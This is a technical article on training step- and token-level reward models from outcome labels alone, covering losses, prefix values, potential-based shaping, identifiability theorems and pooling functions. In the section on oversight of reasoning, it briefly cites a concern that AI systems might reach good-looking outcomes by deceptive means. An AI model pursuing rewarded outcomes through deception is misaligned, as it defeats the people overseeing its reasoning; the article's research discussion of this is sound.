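# Learning token-level and step-level rewards from outcome labels alone

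## Outcome labels, step labels and what a step's reward can mean

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores text, giving better text higher scores. Developers of large language models use reward models to train those models and to pick the best of several finished responses. Most reward models learn from outcome labels. An outcome label applies to a whole response and records whether a person preferred it to another response, or whether its final answer was correct. A step label records whether a single step of a solution is correct. Step labels take much more work to produce, because a person or program has to judge every step.

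Many recent methods try to learn scores for single steps, or even single words, from outcome labels alone. Whether they succeed depends on what such a score should measure, and researchers have meant at least three different things by it.

### From tokens to a single score

A language model writes text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how reinforcement learning for language models assigns responsibility for a result, describes this as a chain of decisions. At each position the model chooses the next token based on the prompt and the tokens so far, and the reward arrives only after the last token. Researchers call the language model in this role the policy. A prefix is the prompt together with the response up to a given token or step. A solution to a grade-school problem runs to roughly 500 tokens. According to Zhang,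 the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, so a single "correct" or "incorrect" label covers about 23,000 choices.

A reward model usually starts life as a language model too. At every token the network computes a vector, the hidden state, and a last layer turns that vector into scores for all possible next tokens. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the researchers removed that last layer and trained the network to output one number instead. The default design in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is a small linear layer on the hidden state of the last token:

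$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h_L + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $L$ tokens, $h_L$ is the hidden state at its last token, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. The last token is a natural choice because these networks process tokens from left to right, so only the last hidden state depends on the entire response.

For preferences, the standard loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It puts the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

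$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which gives a 0.82 probability that the chosen response is preferred and a loss of 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would rise to 1.70. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give 0.20 again, because the loss depends only on the difference. A preference reward model therefore has no natural zero, so the InstructGPT paper adds a constant that brings the average score of human-written demonstrations to 0 before using the model in reinforcement learning.

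For correctness, let $z$ be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score becomes a probability $p = \sigma(r(x,y))$, and the loss is the cross-entropy between that probability and the label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} = -\big[z \log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)\big]$$

With $p = 0.8$, a solution with the right answer costs 0.22 and one with the wrong answer costs 1.61. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set the pattern for this kind of training with GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one by its final answer and nothing else. (Their own loss was the squared error. They report that cross-entropy made a negligible difference.)

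Each formula uses only one hidden state per response, the one at the last token. The same linear layer can produce a number at any earlier token, but neither loss constrains those numbers. A common variant of the correctness case, the default for Cobbe and colleagues, copies the outcome label onto every token of the solution and trains the output at all of them. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) did the same in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, then used the prediction at the final token as the solution's score. So the score normally comes from the last token, even when the outputs at earlier tokens were also trained.

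An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained to score a complete response, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step or token. With step labels, training a PRM is no harder than training an ORM, because one can apply the cross-entropy loss at the end of each step, with that step's label as the target, and add up the losses. An outcome-only method trains a PRM using only outcome labels, so it has no targets for individual steps. Many ways of dividing the reward among the steps fit the same outcome label, and choosing between them requires a further assumption.

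### Why anyone wants a score for each step

Reinforcement learning makes choices that led to high reward more likely. Credit is the share of the final reward assigned to one token or step. When the only reward comes at the end, simple algorithms assign equal credit to every token in the response. Zhang gives GRPO, a widely used algorithm, as an example. If a solution has nineteen good steps and one bad step that makes the answer wrong, all twenty are penalized equally. Lightman and colleagues describe a related problem for the reward model. On hard problems, most sampled solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so another "wrong" label provides little information about what to avoid. Denser rewards are an attempt to assign credit more precisely.

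Reward models are also used for search. The simplest form is best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Cobbe and colleagues did this with N = 100, and it requires only an ORM. A PRM can also rank complete responses if some rule combines its step scores into one score per response. But searching within a solution, by extending several unfinished attempts and discarding the weak ones, requires scoring text that has not reached an answer yet. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used a version of this in one of their training procedures. At each step they generated 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest PRM score and continued from there.

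Oversight of the reasoning itself also matters, because a right answer can follow from wrong steps, and often does on hard problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check model-written solutions line by line. Among the solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems contained an error, compared with 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. An outcome label marks all of these flawed solutions as successes. Uesato and colleagues worry about such cases because no simple check of the answer will catch them, and they give the example of teaching, where the student needs the steps to be right. They also have a longer-term concern that systems might reach good-looking outcomes by deceptive means, which readable reasoning would help people detect.

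These uses call for different numbers. Assigning credit requires knowing how much difference a step made, choosing which unfinished solution to extend requires knowing the chance that it will succeed, and overseeing the reasoning requires knowing whether the step is valid.

### Correctness, value and change in value

Step correctness means that a step is valid given what comes before it, regardless of the final answer. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses this definition for its labels. Uesato and colleagues use a stricter, cumulative version, in which a step is labelled correct only if all the steps so far are correct, so every step after the first mistake is labelled incorrect.

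Prefix value is the expected final reward if a stated policy continues from the prefix. Where the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is the probability of reaching a right answer. One can estimate it by resampling, which means having the policy finish the solution many times from the same prefix and measuring how often the answer is right. The policy must be stated because a strong policy and a weak one can have very different chances of success from the same prefix. Zheng and colleagues object to resampled step labels partly on this ground, since labels made with one model may not suit steps that another model wrote.

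The change in prefix value is the value after a step minus the value before it. Reinforcement learning already has a name for this, the advantage, which Zhang defines as $Q(s,a) - V(s)$: the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, minus the expected reward in state $s$. When a model writes a solution, adding a step to a prefix just gives the next prefix, and no reward arrives in between. The expected reward after taking the step is therefore the value of the longer prefix. Writing $V_t$ for the prefix value after step $t$, and $V_0$ for the value of the prompt alone, the advantage of step $t$ is $V_t - V_{t-1}$. Over a solution of $T$ steps these differences cancel in the middle:

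$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_t - V_{t-1}) = V_T - V_0 = R - V_0$$

The last equality holds because a finished solution has no uncertainty left, so its value is the reward $R$ it receives. The changes therefore add up to exactly the difference between the solution's reward and its expected reward.

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a labelling rule close to this idea for software testing. A step gets a positive label if the resampled success rate after it is high enough relative to the rate before it. This comparison doesn't work when the earlier rate is zero. In that case, and for the first step, the rule uses an absolute cut-off of 0.5.

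The literature uses "process reward" for all of these, sometimes without saying which meaning is intended. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, divide PRMs into those that estimate the probability of reaching the right answer and those that judge correctness. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, explain in a footnote that they mean the second kind. Zhang similarly argues that "credit" should not cover both how well something predicts the outcome and how much it contributed to it.

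### A solution with a repaired mistake

In this example, a policy must work out how many pens Maya has left after she buys 4 boxes of 12 pens each and gives 9 pens away. It writes the four steps in the table below. The prefix values are invented to suit a policy that often rechecks its arithmetic and solves this problem 80% of the time, so $V_0 = 0.80$.

| Step | Valid given what precedes it | All steps so far correct | Prefix value | Change in prefix value |
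|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Four boxes hold 4 × 12 = 48 pens. | yes | yes | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| 2. After giving 9 away she has 48 − 9 = 37. | no | no | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| 3. Check: 37 + 9 = 46, not 48. So 48 − 9 = 39. | yes | no | 0.98 | +0.38 |
| 4. The answer is 39. | yes | no | 1.00 | +0.02 |

The final answer is right, so the outcome label is 1.

Step 2 is wrong, yet its prefix value is 0.60 because this policy usually corrects such errors. A cut-off of 0.5 for turning prefix values into labels would mark the step as good. For a policy that never rechecks its work, the value after the same two lines might be 0.05.

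Step 4 has the highest prefix value in the solution and the smallest change in value. Steps 1, 3 and 4 are equally valid, but if the reward is the change in value, step 3 receives nearly four times as much as step 1 and nineteen times as much as step 4. Most of step 3's reward comes from undoing the error in step 2. The rewards for steps 2 and 3 sum to +0.08, which is what a single correct subtraction would have received if it had also brought the value to 0.98.

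Even the two correctness columns differ at step 3. The labelling instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025) allow a good step to correct an earlier mistake, so step 3 passes. Step 3 and every later step fail under the cumulative rule of Uesato and colleagues.

It is even less clear how to label a step that builds on an earlier error without repairing it. If step 3 had instead been "Shared between two friends, 37 pens make 18 each with one left over", the division would be correct but the number of pens would be wrong. Zheng and colleagues discuss such a case and conclude that correctness after the first error is ambiguous or at least debatable.

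### How people label steps

Lightman and colleagues avoided the question by having their labellers stop at the first error. Their data set, PRM800K, covers solutions to problems from MATH, which is considerably harder than GSM8K. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the solutions with each step on its own line, and human labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step is appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. All other steps are negative. So even these labels depend on progress as well as correctness. The researchers put off deciding whether neutral should count as good or bad until they used the scores.

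The labellers knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution to compare with, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one route. In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the data, they judged several alternative continuations at each step, which was slow and repetitive. In the second phase they read complete solutions, and the task ended at the first negative step. On the pen problem they would have marked step 1 positive and step 2 negative, then stopped without labelling the repair.

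Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for stopping at the first mistake. First, labelling later steps would give step labels a larger information advantage over outcome labels. For a correct solution, both kinds of label carry the same information, that every step is fine. For an incorrect one, the outcome label shows only that a mistake exists, while the step labels also show where it is. Second, where no answer key exists, judging a solution already means looking for its first mistake, so recording its position takes little extra effort.

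In the second phase, the researchers mostly picked wrong-answer solutions that their best PRM so far had rated highly, and they retrained that PRM between ten rounds of collection. As a result, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reach the correct answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. To join the second phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers' judgements on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. The full dataset contains 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing quality-control items and unfinished tasks, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remain for training.

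### Scoring first-error localisation

The same convention gives a natural test for any PRM, called first-error localisation. The model under test must return the index of the first wrong step in a solution, counting from 0, or −1 if every step is correct. ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues, applies this test to 3,400 solutions that twelve open-source language models wrote for problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections. For the pen problem, the right output is 1, even though the final answer is correct.

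Three experts annotated each solution, and when they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded around 30% of the solutions, mostly for lack of agreement. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators had agreed in only 47.8% of cases. Finding the first error is hard even for people with doctoral-level training in mathematics, and the benchmark's labels surely contain some mistakes.

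The headline measure is an F1 score, though not the familiar one built from precision and recall. It is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot a_{\text{flawed}} \cdot a_{\text{flawless}}}{a_{\text{flawed}} + a_{\text{flawless}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{flawed}}$ is the share of flawed solutions for which the model returns exactly the right step, with no credit for being one step off, and $a_{\text{flawless}}$ is the share of flawless solutions for which it returns −1. If a model finds the exact step in 120 of 200 flawed solutions and returns −1 for 90 of 100 flawless ones, its accuracies are 0.60 and 0.90. Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.60 × 0.90 / 1.50 = 0.72. A model that always returned −1 would have accuracies of 0 and 1, which gives an F1 of 0 but an ordinary average of 0.5.

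A PRM outputs a score for each step, so to get the index of the first error, the tester sets a threshold and takes the first step that scores below it. Duan and colleagues give 0.5 as the usual choice, which works if the score is the probability that the step is correct. On the pen problem, no prefix value falls below 0.60, so a PRM that recovered prefix values perfectly would return −1 and miss the error. On a problem that the policy solves one time in ten, the value after a correct first step may still be near 0.1, and the same PRM would report an error at step 0.

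## Why outcome labels leave token rewards undetermined

The simplest way to train token rewards on outcome labels is to fit their sum to the label. If a response has $T$ tokens with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_T$, the loss depends only on that sum, so moving 0.3 from one token to another does not change the loss. Each response gives one equation for $T$ unknowns, which leaves $T-1$ of them free, or 22,999 for a 23,000-token solution of the kind DeepSeek-R1 writes. Preference labels determine slightly less, because adding the same constant to the total reward of every response to a prompt also leaves the loss unchanged.

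Collecting more responses narrows the possible token rewards but never determines them uniquely. A language model processes text from left to right, so its reward for a token can depend on the text before it but not on the text after it. Two responses that begin the same way must therefore have the same rewards for their common tokens. But adding 0.3 to the reward of the last token in any unfinished prefix, and subtracting 0.3 from the reward of whichever token comes next, leaves the total reward of every response unchanged. Even knowing the outcome of every possible response would therefore leave one number undetermined for each unfinished prefix.

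Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, describe token rewards trained from outcome labels alone as "weakly identified". They warn that the learned scores may reflect formatting or other features that happen to correlate with success. Every way of dividing the same total reward among the tokens gives the same loss, so the network's architecture and the course of its training determine which division it learns.

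### An example with two tokens

In this example, a policy writes two tokens, each A or B with equal probability, and only AA is correct. The prefix value is 0.25 at the start, 0.5 after A and 0 after B. The table shows three ways to assign credit to the two tokens.

| Response | Outcome | Change in prefix value | All credit on the last token | Reversed opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | +0.25, +0.50 | 0, +0.75 | −1.00, +1.75 |
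| AB | 0 | +0.25, −0.50 | 0, −0.25 | −1.00, +0.75 |
| BA | 0 | −0.25, 0 | 0, −0.25 | +1.00, −1.25 |
| BB | 0 | −0.25, 0 | 0, −0.25 | +1.00, −1.25 |

In all three columns, the credits for AA sum to 0.75 and those for every other response sum to −0.25. These totals equal the outcome minus the starting value of 0.25, so all three divisions fit the outcomes perfectly. Infinitely many other divisions also fit, because we can choose any credit $a$ for an opening A and any credit $b$ for an opening B, then set the second token's credit to reach the required total.

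After an opening A, a second A receives exactly 1 more than a second B in every column, because the outcomes determine that difference. But they leave open whether A is a better opening than B. The opening A receives 0.5 more than the opening B when credit is the change in value, the same amount when all credit is on the last token, and 2 less in the reversed column.

Small modelling choices can remove the ambiguity without anyone having decided which tokens deserve credit. Suppose a left-to-right model must give AA a total of 1 and every other sequence a total of 0, with no negative rewards. Both tokens of AB must then earn 0. The model scores an opening A before seeing the second token, so that A also earns 0 in AA, and the whole reward for AA falls on its last token. The model cannot instead split each total equally between the two tokens, because the opening A would need different rewards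 in AA and AB. Reinforcement learning researchers had tried several rules for dividing totals before language models made the question pressing. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists methods that split a predicted total by each action's contribution, fit the action rewards by least squares, or spread the total uniformly.

### Reallocations that preserve the best policy

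For training a policy, much of this freedom is harmless. The standard result comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It concerns Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In text generation the state is the prefix and the action is the next token. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Potential-based shaping adds to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ the amount

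$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor on later rewards. The theorem guarantees that this addition never changes which policies are optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the MDP, any other kind of added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is harmless too.)

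With $\gamma = 1$, the usual choice for text, the intermediate potentials cancel, as intermediate prefix values do, so the amounts added along a response sum to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If the potential is 0 at the end of every response, the total reward of each response to a prompt shifts by the same constant, and the ranking of the responses doesn't change.

All three columns of the table can be produced this way from rewards of 0 for the first token and the outcome for the last. Using each unfinished prefix's value as its potential gives the changes in prefix value. A potential of 0.25 for every unfinished prefix gives the last-token column, and potentials of 0.25 at the start, −0.75 after A and 1.25 after B give the reversed column. Every reallocation of a left-to-right reward over text that keeps the total the same is potential-based. Each prefix has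 only one history, so the net amount of reward moved onto its tokens can serve as its potential, and that amount is 0 at both the start and the end.

The condition at the end matters. Suppose a developer adds 0.1 for every line that begins with "Check:". The running bonus doesn't return to 0, so a wrong answer with fifty checks collects 5 while a right answer with none collects 1. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that were not potential-based. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, offers a helpful way to think about the safe kind. For several learning algorithms, it produces the same updates as starting the learner with different initial estimates of how good each action is. (The shaping theorem also underlies a guarantee for credit taken from attention weights.)

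*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), a method for learning from delayed rewards, uses a looser condition. It calls two decision processes return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected total reward in both. Strict return equivalence also requires the expected total to match for every episode. Both conditions guarantee the same optimal policies without restricting the form of the individual rewards, which may depend on the whole sequence. The equal split is therefore acceptable, even though no left-to-right reward can produce it.

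Return equivalence doesn't determine how the return is divided among steps, so Arjona-Medina and colleagues also require the expected sum of later rewards to be zero after every action. They prove that for a given policy this holds exactly when the expected reward at each step is the difference between consecutive Q-values (values of $Q(s,a)$), which in text is the change in prefix value. In the example, the changes in prefix value after an opening A average (0.50 − 0.50)/2 = 0 over the two possible continuations, as required. If all the credit is placed on the last token, the average is (0.75 − 0.25)/2 = 0.25, because the last token receives part of the credit for the opening A.

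Redistributing reward so that the expected future reward is zero speeds up learning, because the learner can judge an action by averaging its immediate rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues stress that learning with other redistributions still works, because the optimal policies are the same, but can be much slower.

### The same best policy with different errors

Suppose a PRM's user takes the first token with negative credit as the first error. In BA, that token is the B if credit is the change in prefix value, but the A under last-token credit. The reversed division gives negative credit to the first token of AA, so the user would mark an error in the only correct response. A learner that maximises total credit would still learn to write AA under all three divisions.

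Search has the same problem. Suppose a search procedure keeps whichever of the two openings has the higher credit. It keeps A when credit is the change in prefix value, but under the reversed division it keeps B, from which it cannot succeed. Under last-token credit, the two openings tie. The shaping theorem applies only to a learner that adds up all the credits, including the later ones that cancel earlier ones.

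*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the general point that whether an ambiguity in a learned reward matters depends on what the reward is used to compute. Changing the potential does not affect the optimal policy. But first-error localisation depends on the individual credits, so almost any change of potential can alter its result.

### What outcome data do identify

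Outcome data identify the prefix values of the policy that generated the responses. Each response is a random continuation of every prefix it passes through. As Gao and colleagues point out, its outcome is therefore a random 0-or-1 sample of the value of each of those prefixes, and labelling them all with that outcome doesn't imply that each step was correct. In the example, about 200 of 400 responses begin with A. The fraction of those that are correct is an estimate of the value after A, with a standard error of about 0.035. With enough responses, we can estimate all the prefix values and take differences.

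Estimating the value of a prefix directly from outcome labels requires enough responses that share it. After twenty choices between two equally likely tokens, only about one response in a million starts with any particular prefix. Real solutions are far longer, and most of their prefixes occur once in the data. A network then has to generalize from similar prefixes, and the data alone do not determine which prefixes count as similar. The data give no estimate for prefixes that the policy never generates.

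Early steps are also statistically harder to evaluate. In the model from *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one, so the evidence in the final outcome shrinks by a factor $\eta < 1$ per step. With a signal strength of 0.2 and 10,000 outcomes, Emadi calculates that only about the last 47 steps can be evaluated from outcomes if $\eta = 0.85$, and about the last 72 if $\eta = 0.90$. Emadi therefore argues that nearly constant predictions for early steps may be the best that value networks trained on outcomes can produce from the available evidence. The argument depends on how quickly the signal fades in practice, which Emadi links to the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's continuations are.

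Even perfect prefix values would not determine which steps are correct. Suppose an answer is right exactly when every step is valid. Since AA is right, both its tokens are valid, so AB goes wrong at its second token. For BA, either B is an invalid opening, or B is a valid opening but neither A nor B is a valid continuation. The first error is at index 0 in the first case and index 1 in the second, but all the outcomes and prefix values are the same in both.

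Real solutions do not even follow that rule, since many on hard problems reach a right answer despite a wrong step. Inferring step correctness from outcomes requires a further assumption, such as that a large fall in prefix value marks a mistake. That assumption works on the pen problem, but it would miss a mistake that rarely affects the final answer.

### The theorems of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under a condition on the data, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. This seems at first to contradict the points above.

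They consider an MDP with $H$ steps. Every state-action pair has a true reward $r^\star$, but the data show only the total for each trajectory, meaning each complete sequence of states and actions. The learner picks from a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, the function $\hat r$ whose totals best match the data in squared error. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total of a policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its expected total under the fitted one. With $n$ trajectories from a data-collecting policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$, their first theorem gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $\pi$,

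$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. Half the data can thus serve to fit the rewards and the other half, with those rewards filled in, can go to any offline algorithm that expects step rewards. A corollary bounds the resulting policy's shortfall by the algorithm's own error plus a term of this form, provided the data cover every policy the algorithm might return. A version for preferences has an extra factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

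The coverage condition is that $C_{\text{sa}}$, the state-action concentrability coefficient, must not be too large:

$$C_{\text{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}}) = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s,a)}.$$

Here $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi$ reaches state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. For example, suppose a task consists of twenty choices between A and B, and its state records only how many choices have been made. The data policy chooses at random and the new policy always chooses A. At each step, the new policy chooses A twice as often as the data policy, so the coefficient is 2. But the complete trajectory of twenty A's is $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, times as likely under the new policy. Earlier analyses often depended on that larger ratio, and avoiding it is the paper's main advance.

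For text, most of this improvement disappears because the last state contains the entire response so far, which makes the state-action coefficient as large as the ratio for complete trajectories. Jia and colleagues make this point when they extend their analysis to direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. In the twenty-choice example, the coefficient would rise from 2 to 1,048,576, and the bound would require about 500,000 times as many responses for the same accuracy. The guarantee remains useful when a policy stays close to the one that generated the data, or when many histories lead to the same state.

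Even with good coverage, the theorem bounds only the error in a policy's expected total, not the error at any one step. Its proof uses a lemma that if the errors $r^\star - \hat r$ have small sums along trajectories from the data policy, their sums are also small for other well-covered policies. Many trajectories pass through a commonly visited state, so if the error accumulated before or after that state varied widely, the totals would vary too and the fit would be poor. Each partial sum must therefore be nearly constant given the state, but that constant can be large. Jia and colleagues note that individual errors may have large, equal magnitudes and opposite signs. If two rewards differ at each step by the change in a potential that is 0 at the start and the end, their totals are identical, so the theorem's left-hand side is 0 however wrong the individual rewards are.

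Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, provide a number for this gap. Their reward process coefficient compares any two candidate rewards $r$ and $r'$:

$$\kappa = \sup_{r \neq r'} \frac{\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\big[(r_h - r'_h)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(R(\tau;r) - R(\tau;r'))^2\big]}.$$

The numerator measures how much the two candidates differ step by step, and the denominator measures how much their predicted outcomes $R$ differ on a trajectory $\tau$. If the candidates agree on every total but divide it differently among the steps, the denominator is 0 and $\kappa$ is infinite. The step rewards then can't be recovered, but when outcomes are sums, Ren and Xie's guarantee for policy learning doesn't involve $\kappa$. They find that replacing step rewards with one noisy total increases the number of trajectories needed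 by a factor of $H$.

The assumption that the outcome is a sum of step rewards also matters. Ren and Xie show that if the outcome is 1 only when all $H$ steps succeed, even learning a good policy can require on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, with $C_{\text{sa}}$ at most 2. For twenty steps, their bound implies that an expected shortfall below 1/8 requires at least 262,144 trajectories. One can always write such an outcome as a sum by assigning the whole reward to the last token, but then the state must include every earlier step, which brings back the coverage problem. Emadi likewise says that Jia and colleagues' result does not extend to long reasoning chains, because the coverage coefficient grows exponentially with length.

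The result also does not automatically carry over to a learner that gathers its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step task whose reward depends on $d$ parameters. The number of samples needed grows roughly as $d^2$ with step rewards, but exponentially in $d$ with outcomes alone.

Jia and colleagues also study the case where a learner can resample from any state and so estimate values directly. They prove that the advantage of any policy $\mu$ is a safe reward, because a policy's expected total advantage equals $J(\pi) - J(\mu)$, and $J(\mu)$ does not depend on $\pi$. They also give a counterexample showing that Q-values are not safe. In it, the first move earns no reward. Going left leads to a choice between rewards of 1 and 0, and going right leads to a choice between 2/3 and 1/2. The policy $\mu$ goes left and would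 take the smaller reward on either side.

| Route | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then the larger reward | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right, then the larger reward | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner that maximises the sum of Q-values goes right and loses 1/3, while one that maximises the sum of advantages correctly goes left. Yet the advantage of the first move alone is 0 for left and 1/2 for right. Someone who compared first-step advantages to find the mistake in a solution would therefore blame left, the move the best policy makes, because these advantages are calculated with $\mu$ making the later moves, and $\mu$ chooses badly.

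## Combining step scores into one prediction

A small scoring layer converts the hidden state at the end of every token, sentence or step into a score. A pooling function, such as a sum, then combines the scores $s_1, \dots, s_T$ into one prediction $P$ for the whole response. The loss compares $P$ with the outcome label, as it would for an ORM. After training, the developer can drop the pooling function and keep the step scores.

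The choice of pooling function is an assumption about how the quality of a solution depends on the quality of its steps. If the step scores are summed, enough good steps can outweigh a bad one, whereas if the prediction is the maximum of the steps' error probabilities, one bad step is enough to fail the solution.

### The gradient that each step receives

Training changes each score in proportion to the gradient of the loss, which the chain rule splits into two factors:

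$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_t} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P}\cdot\frac{\partial P}{\partial s_t}$$

The factor $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial P$ is the same for every step of a response. Only $\partial P/\partial s_t$ can differ between steps, and it depends on the pooling function.

| Pooling function | Prediction $P$ | $\partial P/\partial s_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_t s_t$ | 1 for every step |
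| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$ | $1/T$ for every step |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | 1 for the highest-scoring step, 0 for the others |

If a chosen response has a pooled score of 2.0 and a rejected one has 0.5, the Bradley-Terry loss has a gradient of size 0.18 with respect to each pooled score. Under a sum, training pushes every token score in the chosen response up and every token score in the rejected response down, each with strength 0.18. Under a mean over 100 tokens, the strength is 0.0018 per token. Under a maximum, training pushes only the highest token score in each response.

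Equal pushes within a response do not produce equal scores, because one network computes all the scores with the same parameters. If a phrase appears equally often in chosen and rejected responses, the pushes on its score roughly cancel. If it appears mostly in rejected responses, its score falls. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026; a different group from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie) call these equal pushes "uniform assignment" and object that they cannot distinguish a wrong step from the correct steps before it. The objection is right for a single wrong solution but too strong for a large data set. Solutions that share an opening can show which later step went wrong, as AA and AB do in the two-token example, although real solutions rarely share long openings.

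### Summed and averaged token scores

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, compared several pooling functions for preferences. Their network gives each token a score between 0 and 1, and they train the pooled scores on rankings of several responses, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model to more than two candidates. (Rewards read from log-likelihood ratios are sums of token scores too.)

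Summing the scores favours long responses because every score is positive. Suppose every token in two responses scores 0.5, and one response has 60 tokens while the other has 50. The sums are 30 and 25, which gives a 0.993 probability that a judge prefers the longer response, even though none of its tokens is better. Taking the mean removes this bias, but it assumes that quality is an average over tokens, so a single false statement matters less in a longer response.

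Yang and colleagues also tried a soft maximum, for tasks where one key token might matter more than several mediocre ones:

$$P = C\,\beta \log \sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{s_t/\beta}$$

Here $C$ is the average length of the responses in the comparison and $\beta$ is a temperature, which they set to 2. Replacing $\beta$ with $-\beta$ gives a soft minimum. They tested all four functions by training language models on the resulting token scores. In one task the model wrote five-token prompts that help another model classify text, and in the other it wrote news summaries. The table shows classification accuracy for the first three data sets and ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, for the last two.

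| Pooling function | SST-2 | Yelp Polarity | AG News | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92.6 | 94.7 | 82.8 | 40.94 | 33.62 |
| Sum | 92.6 | 94.7 | 82.8 | 40.70 | 33.27 |
| Soft minimum | 91.9 | 94.4 | 82.4 | 40.78 | 33.57 |
| Soft maximum | 91.2 | 94.8 | 83.3 | 39.98 | 32.50 |

The sum and the mean are equivalent for prompts because all prompts have five tokens. Yang and colleagues take the results on Yelp and AG News as support for the key-token idea, but the gaps are 0.1 and 0.5 points, and the standard deviations range from 0.5 to 1.5. On summaries, the differences are larger than the spread between training runs. The researchers explain the soft maximum's weak performance on summaries by saying that a few keywords can hardly identify a good summary.

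Another possible explanation is that the four functions differ on summaries mostly in how they treat length, which would also explain why they hardly differ on prompts of fixed length. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 2$, the soft maximum gives the highest-scoring token at most 1.65 times the gradient of the lowest, so it barely singles out any token. But it depends heavily on length. For the responses of 60 and 50 tokens above, the soft maximum as published gives the longer one a lead of 20, four times its lead under the sum, and the soft minimum gives the shorter one a lead of 20.

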